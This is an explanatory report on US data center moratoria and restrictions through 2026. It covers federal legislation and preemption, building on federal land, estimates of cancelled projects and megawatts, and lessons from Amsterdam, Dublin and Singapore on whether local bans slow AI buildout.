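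Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would halt construction of data centers above 20 megawatts nationwide until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to *We've seen the data center hysterics before*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece opposing the bill. Bernard adds that Congress would also have to pass broad labor protections to end the halt. Unlike the local moratoria, the bill uses data centers as leverage to regulate AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a construction ban would also hold back cloud computing and quantum computing.

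Trump has opposed the restrictions mostly through persuasion. He condemned New York's pause the day after Hochul ordered it and accused her of acting for political reasons (Combs, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*, 2026). On August 31 he wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they want to be "backwards and poor", and urged them to "let Data Reign" (ABC11, *'Let Data Reign'*, 2026).

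#### The December 2026 permitting law

The most important federal measure so far is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, the House followed 249 to 176 on December 1, and Trump signed it two days later. It sets tighter deadlines for federal environmental reviews and gives developers more protection from lawsuits. It also limits some state powers, such as delaying certain interstate power lines and challenging projects over water quality.

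The federal permitting law does not change who decides where data centers are built. Most data centers stand on private land and need state and local approval, so the law should speed up the power lines that serve them more than the data centers, according to Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*. The law also offers local governments technical help in assessing proposed projects.

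The bill also responds to one of the main local complaints by directing federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, estimated that the industry would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under the old policy (Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). If the rule works, towns will have less reason to cite electricity bills, but it does nothing about noise or water. More than 120 legal scholars urged House leaders to amend the bill heavily or reject it, according to Gumm (2026), in *From Data Centers to Silencing Community Voices*.

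### Data centers on federal land

Developers can get around local bans by building on federal land, without any new preemption law. Trump's July 2025 order directed the Interior Department to offer sites on land it manages and the military to lease sites on its bases. The Army has since sought developers for some of its installations.

A town cannot enforce its zoning rules against the federal government, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme and gives Congress power over federal property. But a private company that leases federal land does not automatically share the government's immunity. Whether local zoning applies to the company depends on the kind of land.

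States have transferred jurisdiction over land on some military bases to the federal government. Local laws passed after the transfer generally don't apply in these "federal enclaves" unless Congress has allowed them, so a county moratorium adopted today would probably not apply to a data center there. Many bases include both enclave land and land under ordinary state jurisdiction, so a developer would have to check the parcel's history.

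On most land managed by the Interior Department, state law still applies to private companies unless it conflicts with federal law. In *Ventura County v. Gulf Oil* (1979), a federal appeals court held that a California county could not use its zoning to stop a company from drilling under a federal oil lease, and the Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion. But in *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. The Court assumed that the state could not decide how federal land may be used, but it treated limiting the environmental damage from that use as a separate matter. A county therefore probably can't ban a federally approved data center on Interior land, but a state could enforce reasonable limits on its pollution.

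A data center on federal land also needs water, roads and power lines from outside the boundary, and state utility regulators usually have some authority over the power. A pause on state environmental permits like New York's might stop a project on a base too, because the federal Clean Air Act generally requires facilities on federal land to follow state air pollution rules.

### The case for and against a federal override

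Supporters of an override argue that a town voting on data centers weighs its own noise and water use against its own tax revenue and leaves out the benefits of more computing power, including military ones, to the rest of the country. No single refusal does much harm, but hundreds could leave the United States short of computing power in its competition with China. Scott Segal of Bracewell, a law firm with energy clients, told Bloomberg Law that the country will not end up deciding against data centers, because "It's too important" (Bracewell, 2026). The firm's summary cites federal control over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as a precedent.

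Congress almost certainly has the power to override data center bans, because data centers serve customers across state lines and Congress can regulate interstate commerce. The president's power to do so alone is much more doubtful. Overcash (2026) argued in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that Trump already has the legal tools to override state moratoria. One possible tool is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct contracts and finance production for national defense. Trump invoked it in April 2026 for energy infrastructure, including data centers, according to Sheridan Express (2026). But the act does not expressly allow presidents to override zoning. During the Korean War, the Supreme Court ordered President Truman to return steel mills he had seized without authority from Congress.

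The judge in Oakland's case relied on the federal war powers to strike down the city's ordinance, which applied to the Navy and targeted weapons. A moratorium that covers every commercial data center and cites noise would be harder to strike down on those grounds, although one that stopped a facility built for the military might not survive.

Companies can also bring their own claims against state restrictions. Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers* predicts they will argue that existing federal law overrides some of these restrictions or that the restrictions burden interstate commerce.

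#### The cell tower model

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 offers supporters a more moderate model. Reason cites it as evidence that federal limits on local zoning are nothing new. Under the act, towns still decide where cell towers go, but with five main limits:

- they may not prohibit wireless service, directly or in effect;
- they may not unreasonably favor one company over another that offers an equivalent service;
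- they must decide within a reasonable time;
- they must put a refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence;
- they may not refuse a tower because of its radio emissions if it meets federal limits.

Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a company denied permission to build a cell tower can sue within 30 days. A similar law for data centers would probably void outright bans and the longer moratoria but leave Loudoun County's case-by-case review in place. Because federal rules now cover electricity costs, Congress could also bar towns from citing those costs when they reject a data center, as it did with radio emissions from cell towers.

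The comparison with cell towers is weak in one respect. A cell tower has to stand near the people who use it, so a town that refuses one leaves its own residents and visitors without a signal. A data center can serve customers hundreds of miles away, so one town's ban does not deprive anyone of service, and a town that accepts a data center may get little from it that it would otherwise lack.

Opponents of an override argue that land use is among the oldest local powers, and that the people who vote on a data center will live with its noise, water use and traffic. They can also say that if the project is valuable to the whole country, the developer should be able to offer a town enough to accept it. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* argues more broadly that communities need control over data centers to hold technology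 companies accountable for what their AI does to workers and tenants. That is a good reason for a campaigner to oppose preemption, but a town would take a risk by putting it in an ordinance, given what happened to Oakland's nuclear-free ordinance.

The national security argument depends on how many places ban data centers. A ban does the country little harm if the developer can move to another county. The harm would grow if governors carry out their promises in states with 40 percent of pending capacity. Even then, supporters of the argument would have to explain why federal land and willing cities such as Umatilla could not supply enough sites.

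Public opinion makes an override difficult for now. In a September 2026 Pew survey, about three in five Americans did not want a new data center in their community. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) classified the positions of 393 candidates who won seats in Congress. Only three supported development without also favoring some restriction, while 61 supported a ban or moratorium at the federal, state or local level. Democrats will control both chambers in January 2027, but based on these numbers, neither a broad override nor the Sanders moratorium has an obvious majority.

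## What data center restrictions have done to construction

In 2026, local opposition stopped or delayed many proposed data centers in the United States, yet the amount under construction reached a record. Most of the projects that towns stop have not started construction, and a developer who meets a ban can wait, shrink the project or build somewhere else. Restrictions reduce the total amount of computing only when a project is canceled and nobody makes up for it elsewhere.

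### Cancelled, delayed, redesigned or moved

Residents of Peculiar, a small city in Missouri, organized against a $1.5 billion data center proposed by Diode Ventures. In October 2024 the city moved to strike data centers from its zoning ordinance, which blocked the project, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*.

It is unclear whether a $1 billion data center proposed for Howell Township, Michigan, has been cancelled or only delayed. Two developers wanted to build it on 1,077 acres of mostly agricultural land. The township's planning commission voted against rezoning the land in September 2025, and the county's planning commission did the same on November 19. The next day the township board passed a six-month moratorium. In December, hours before the board was due to vote on the rezoning, the developers withdrew and said they would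 honor the moratorium. The township treasurer expected them to apply again once the new rules were ready, Planet Detroit (2025) reported.

Howell Township's moratorium did not force the applicants to withdraw their rezoning request. The township's attorney said the board could still have voted on it, although the site plan would have needed a waiver. The Livingston Post's *Data center opponents say rezoning request withdrawal gives control back to township* reported that the pause covered only future proposals. Two advisory votes against the project and a crowd of angry residents explain the withdrawal at least as well as the moratorium does. But the pause has lasted much longer than planned. WHMI's *Howell Twp Considers Ban on NDAs* reported that it was still in effect in November 2026, and about to expire, when the township scheduled a hearing on changes to its data center ordinance.

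A flat refusal was less effective in Saline Township, south of Howell. The township turned down a data center project but settled with the developer five weeks later, and a data center was under construction there by July 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026).

Washington Township, north of Detroit, is a clearer case of delay. Prologis withdrew its rezoning application for a 312-acre site in May 2026 and told the township it would wait for a data center ordinance before going ahead (Lada (2026)).

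In November 2024, DC Blox withdrew its proposal for a $500 million data center of up to 195,000 square feet in Henrico County, Virginia, after county staff and residents raised concerns about noise and appearance. Three months later it announced a smaller design for the same site, a single-story building of 65,000 square feet. The new plan put the building farther from homes, on a part of the property that needed no rezoning.

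In May 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, after residents objected to the height of the buildings and the noise. In August it announced a similar project elsewhere in the Buckeye area, near the airport, this time with the mayor's support.

### The $64 billion estimate

News reports have often cited an estimate that opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of American data centers. The estimate comes from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, which sells detailed versions of its reports. Its researchers worked from local news, government filings, petitions and social media between May 2024 and March 2025, though some of the events they list are older. They counted 16 projects, six of them "blocked" ($18 billion) and ten "delayed" ($46 billion). Three of the delayed projects had no published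 price, so the total excludes them.

A project counts as "blocked" if the developer withdrew it because of opposition, even if the developer then proposed a similar one nearby. The blocked total therefore includes Tract's $14 billion and DC Blox's $500 million. Without those two, it comes to about $3.3 billion, or 5 percent of the $64 billion.

The delays also varied widely. Local officials had approved at least three of the ten delayed projects by March 2025. One of them, in Santa Clara, California, had been delayed five months, and the $79 million listed for it was the price of the property. Data Center Watch warned that blaming the delays on opposition alone would oversimplify their causes, since utilities, regulation and the market also contributed.

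The largest project on the list was the Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion plan for 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield in Manassas, Virginia. It was listed as delayed, but QTS, one of its two developers, abandoned it in July 2026, S&P Global reported. The other, Compass, had already withdrawn, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Counting the project as cancelled raises the cancelled share of the $64 billion from 5 percent to about 43 percent. No ban was involved; the county had approved the rezoning, and opponents fought it in court.

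Later counts are much larger, and two other trackers now publish their own. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, and valued them at $64 billion. Heatmap Pro, a data service, puts the value of cancellations at about $130 billion for that quarter and at least $260 billion for the first nine months of the year (Heatmap News, *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

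| Period | Source of the count | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To March 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 16 | $64 billion |
| April–June 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | Not given | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch, in Fortune | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
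| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae, in Johnson | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Heatmap Pro, in Heatmap News | Cancelled | Not given | $130 billion |

Adding these figures would count some projects twice, because the first estimate and the 2025 total overlap by three months, and a project can be listed as delayed in one report and as blocked in a later one. The gap between Relae's and Heatmap Pro's figures for the same quarter also shows how much the totals depend on which projects a tracker finds and how it estimates their cost. Heatmap thinks its total is too low because planned investment is disclosed for only about 60 percent of projects.

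Formal bans account for a small part of the cancellations. Of Relae's 16, local governments denied seven as individual projects and stopped four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Some of the developers who withdrew may have expected a ban.

### Blocked megawatts and real ones

Electrical capacity is a better measure of how much computing a refusal prevents than a dollar figure, which combines the cost of buildings, land and computer chips. Heatmap Pro counted 25 cancelled projects in 2025, up from six the year before, and the 25 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

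| Compared with | Gigawatts | 4.7 gigawatts as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Under construction in the main North American markets, mid-2026 | 7.5 | 63% |
| US capacity that developers planned to open in 2026 | About 12 | 39% |
| Growth in US data center power demand, 2025 to 2026 | 18 | 26% |
| Total US data center power demand, 2026 | 82.3 | 6% |
| Large US projects waiting for grid connections | More than 1,000 | Less than 0.5% |

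The construction figure comes from Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, an article on a survey by that property firm. The survey covers only the main markets, so the figure makes the cancellations look more important than they are. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the two biggest cloud companies alone have more than 5 gigawatts under construction for their own use. The 12 gigawatts comes from the research firm Sightline Climate, and Knuhtsen and colleagues consider that estimate unreliable. The two demand figures come from S&P Global, which forecasts demand of 82.3 gigawatts in 2026, 28 percent more than in 2025.

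The queue in the last row is so long because requesting power costs developers little. Suppose a developer has one customer who needs 300 megawatts, and applies in three counties to see which approves first. Anyone counting proposals will record 900 megawatts. If two counties refuse and the third approves, a tracker will record 600 megawatts blocked, even though the refusals only changed where the 300-megawatt data center was built.

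Texas has the best figures on how common phantom demand is. By April 2026 its grid operator was assessing requests from large customers for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. Data centers accounted for more than 87 percent of that. Knuhtsen and colleagues checked the projects and classed 311 gigawatts of the data center requests as phantom demand, which leaves roughly 46 gigawatts, or about an eighth, as credible.

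If the projects cancelled in 2025 were as speculative as that queue, the real loss would be about 0.6 gigawatts rather than 4.7. This is probably too low, because a project that reaches a public hearing usually has a specific site, which many requests to a utility lack. But such projects are still at an early stage. In the cancellations that Uptime Institute (2026) reviewed from the first six weeks of 2026, nobody had invested in physical infrastructure.

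### Moving within the United States

No tracker follows a withdrawn project to its next site, so the evidence that restrictions move data centers consists mostly of individual cases like Tract's. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that experienced developers hold land in several places so they can move a project. Developers often withdraw before a vote, because a formal rejection would give opponents in other counties something to cite. Then they go to a friendlier place, file a changed design, or look for old industrial sites and unincorporated land (land outside any city), where fewer officials have to approve a project.

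Developers in Texas have an especially strong reason to choose unincorporated land, because cities can zone while counties have little power over private land. Hill County learned this when it repealed its moratorium after 23 days. The Cloudburst data center at San Marcos, planned for 1.2 gigawatts, won county approval in April 2026. The city of San Marcos banned data centers two months later, but a city's zoning generally stops at the city limits. The largest campuses, though, need hundreds of acres and would probably go to the countryside even without city restrictions.

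The state controls the power grid even where county officials have no authority. In the summer of 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused nearly 50 gigawatts of grid connection requests and ordered an audit (Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*). Developers cannot avoid the pause by crossing a city line, but they could still generate their own power on site, which more and more companies are doing anyway.

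Many data center moratoria have had no project to displace. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that runs through 2031, although nobody had proposed a data center there, and Santa Fe County, New Mexico, passed an 18-month pause in June 2026 (Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*). Knuhtsen and colleagues found no data centers in four Indiana counties that had enacted pauses, and less than 5 megawatts planned in all of Maine when its governor vetoed a statewide halt. Most of California's bans on genetically modified crops also had little or nothing to stop.

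A ban in a county with no planned data centers can still matter later if a project displaced from elsewhere might have gone there. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. If the neighbors of every refused project did the same, developers would have to go farther each time, and moving would cost more.

### Amsterdam, Dublin and Singapore

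Three cities abroad restricted data centers before the current American wave, so there has been more time to see the effects. The industry kept growing in each city's region.

#### Amsterdam

In July 2019 Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centers for a year because the buildings were taking up scarce land and grid capacity. Both began accepting them again in 2020 under stricter rules. Amsterdam confined data centers to certain districts, required efficient cooling and limited growth to about 670 megavolt-amperes by 2030, which is very roughly 670 megawatts. Projects that already had permits continued, so capacity kept rising during and after the pause.

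Meta then planned one of Europe's largest data centers in Zeewolde, a farming town about 50 kilometers east of Amsterdam. Amsterdam's restrictions may not have been the reason, since a project that size needed far more land than the city could have offered. The town council approved the plan in December 2021. The plan caused a national argument, and in February 2022 the Dutch government halted new data centers of the largest kind for nine months. Meta dropped the project that year. National rules have since confined data centers of that size to a few places in the north.

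#### Dublin

Ireland restricted data centers through its power grid. In late 2021 the energy regulator told EirGrid, which runs the national grid, to judge each data center's request for a connection by the center's location and ability to supply its own power. EirGrid said it did not expect to connect new ones around Dublin until about 2028. Companies that already had contracts could still build and fill their data centers. Data centers' electricity use kept growing during the pause, from 14 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024.

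Local government had less success. In 2022 councillors in South Dublin, where many of Ireland's data centers are, voted for a development plan that barred new ones. The national government ordered them to remove the ban.

#### Singapore

Singapore stopped releasing land for new data centers in 2019 and did not resume until January 2022. Data centers were using about 7 percent of the country's electricity. After the pause, the government chose among applicants and set strict efficiency standards. It awarded about 80 megawatts to four groups of companies in 2023 and promised at least 300 megawatts more in 2024. By then the country had about 1.4 gigawatts in operation, so the 2023 awards equaled only about 6 percent of that capacity.

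The strongest evidence of displacement comes from Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor had almost no data centers when Singapore's pause began, and it has since become one of the fastest-growing markets in Asia. Companies could serve customers in Singapore from there with little delay. Johor's cheaper land and power also contributed to the growth, as did a surge in global demand for AI computing after the pause ended. Johor officials later began turning down some applications because of the strain on water and electricity.

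Singapore's national government could decide how much data center capacity to build across the whole country and keep to that decision. An American town can't control what gets built outside its borders, and a developer who leaves one town can usually find another without leaving the country.

### Can local restrictions slow AI?

The argument that restrictions can slow construction starts with the scarcity of grid connections and vacant space. In several metropolitan areas a new grid connection takes seven to ten years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and a company that loses a site cannot easily rent space instead. Only 1.4 percent of the capacity in the main markets was vacant in mid-2026, and tenants had already leased 80.4 percent of what was under construction. Local opposition was also succeeding more often. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition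 in 2026 were canceled, and that roughly $1 trillion of investment faced opposition.

Delay can hurt a project nearly as much as refusal. Oracle plans to use a large AI campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and told investors in June 2026 that it would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects it to be ready in 2029. The developers had applied to run the campus on gas turbines, which needed a new pipeline. In March 2026 the state land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and the state's environment department, citing about 7,155 comments, ordered a public hearing on the turbines. In April Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline's route. The residents who opposed the project never won a local ban, but they lengthened a process that already had many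 steps, and the lack of a pipeline caused the rest of the delay.

Knuhtsen and colleagues, by contrast, argue that opposition often stops speculative rezonings but seldom stops a project that has money, permits and equipment. Between December 2025 and June 2026, they changed their forecast of the capacity that the biggest companies would build for themselves by the end of the year by only about 1 percent, and their forecast for leased data centers by less than 5 percent.

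The most important argument is about equipment. Makers of transformers and other electrical gear have sold most of their output three to four years ahead. If a refused project gives up its place in line, the next buyer takes it, and the country ends up with the same number of data centers in different locations. On this view, a town's refusal slows AI only if land and permits are scarcer than transformers.

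Data center construction has kept growing despite the moratoria. Capacity under construction in the main markets rose 24.8 percent in a year to a record, and Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* found that new projects were also increasing. In May 2026 Moody's raised its forecast of spending by the six largest cloud companies, according to Fortune. Developers can also build on federal land, in cities that want data centers, such as Umatilla, or in other countries.

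But a forecast for 2026 reveals little about the effect of restrictions passed that year, because a data center can take more than four years from the purchase of land to completion, according to SemiAnalysis. Most of the data centers that opened this year got their sites before the backlash, and refusals made now would affect completions around 2029 or 2030. The analysis also dates from June, before New York's pause, the Texas freeze on grid connections and an election in which several incoming governors promised to stop construction. Its publisher sells competing data to investors, which gives it a reason to disparage other estimates, but the Texas queue is good evidence for its point about speculative projects.

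Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* tracks about $3 trillion of American projects due to start between 2026 and 2030, an average of $600 billion a year. Heatmap's $260 billion of cancellations is about 9 percent of the five-year total, but the third quarter's $130 billion would come to $520 billion over a full year, close to the annual average of planned starts. Neither comparison measures lost construction, because many of the cancelled projects would never have started and some will reappear elsewhere.

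Demand is growing by about 18 gigawatts a year, so permanently losing the 4.7 gigawatts cancelled in 2025 would put the country roughly three months behind. If only one in eight of those gigawatts would have been built, the delay would be about 12 days. Both estimates assume that nobody replaced the lost capacity. The value of cancelled projects more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, which would push the upper estimate past six months.

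Restrictions would probably affect AI less than they affect data centers. Data centers also run websites, video and office software, and a company short of space can give its AI work priority. Developers can also train models far from users, so they can move training to a remote site or another country more easily than they can move services that must respond quickly.

A larger slowdown would require restrictions on most of the good sites at once. To keep total capacity a full year behind, they would have to prevent a year's growth and keep developers from making it up later. State pauses could come closer to that than town bans, because one order from a governor can cover every county in the state.
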